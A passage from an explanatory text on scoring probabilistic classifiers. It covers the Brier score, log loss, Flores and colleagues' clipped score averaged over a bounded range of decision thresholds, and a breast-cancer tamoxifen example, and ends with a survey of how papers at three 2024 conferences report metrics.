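This is half the squared error of the prediction, and the result for negative items is similar. The Brier score, the average squared error, is therefore twice the average loss when all thresholds are equally likely. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the model reports the correct probabilities. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, averages the same losses but weights threshold c by 1/[c(1 − c)], so extreme thresholds count most.

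Few decisions involve all possible thresholds. In 2017 Melissa Assel and colleagues criticized the Brier score for including thresholds that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues reproduced the Assel group's simulated data, in which a test that never finds a patient gets a better (lower) ordinary Brier score than a highly sensitive test, 0.20 compared with 0.41.

The remedy that Flores and colleagues propose is to average only over a plausible range from a to b. It requires hardly any extra computation. One moves every prediction below a up to a and every prediction above b down to b, which they call clipping. With y equal to 1 for positive items and 0 for negative ones, the average cost is

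[mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / [2(b − a)]

(The main text of their paper omits the 2, which doesn't affect rankings.) For example, a negative item with s = 0.3 is a false positive at every threshold between 0.05 and 0.20, so its average cost should be 0.125. The formula gives the same value, (0.04 − 0.0025)/0.30. Over this range, the highly sensitive test in the simulated data scores 0.12 and the test that finds nobody scores 0.35.

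Flores and colleagues also tried the score on real data about breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, but recommendations for that threshold range from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regression models with two versions of XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), one of which was adjusted for a 2% threshold. Over all thresholds, the adjusted version had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best score, about 18% lower than the others. Being adjusted for a threshold inside that range gave it an advantage, but one would build a model for this decision the same way.

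Such scores are rare in practice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to examine 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and checked a few by hand. Among papers with binary classifiers, 56% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, which focuses on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a conference on health, 79% reported the AUC. Fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules.

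In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) propose weighting the thresholds in the range by how plausible they are, rather than treating them all as equally likely. They report that the resulting scores still work well when the weights are badly wrong. Flores and colleagues object that experts can usually give limits but not a whole distribution. The evidence for the weighted scores is also mixed. In a case study of a wind farm selling electricity, the weighted scores ranked models in closer agreement with profit than any standard measure did, but the median correlation was only 0.16, and the 5th percentile was negative.

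Averaging over thresholds also assumes that a user's costs stay on a fixed scale when the threshold changes. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) warns that the costs behind decision curves may also be unsuitable for comparisons across several thresholds, and recommends deriving costs from the clinical situation. In the factory, a lower U_01 both lowers the threshold and increases how much utility is at stake, so low thresholds should get more weight than a uniform average gives them.

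Bounded scores suit a developer whose users will each know their own threshold when they classify. A manager who will still be unsure about U_01 when classifying must use one threshold for every component, and should calculate it from the averaged matrix. If U_01 is equally likely to be −249.25 or −335, that threshold is about 0.099.
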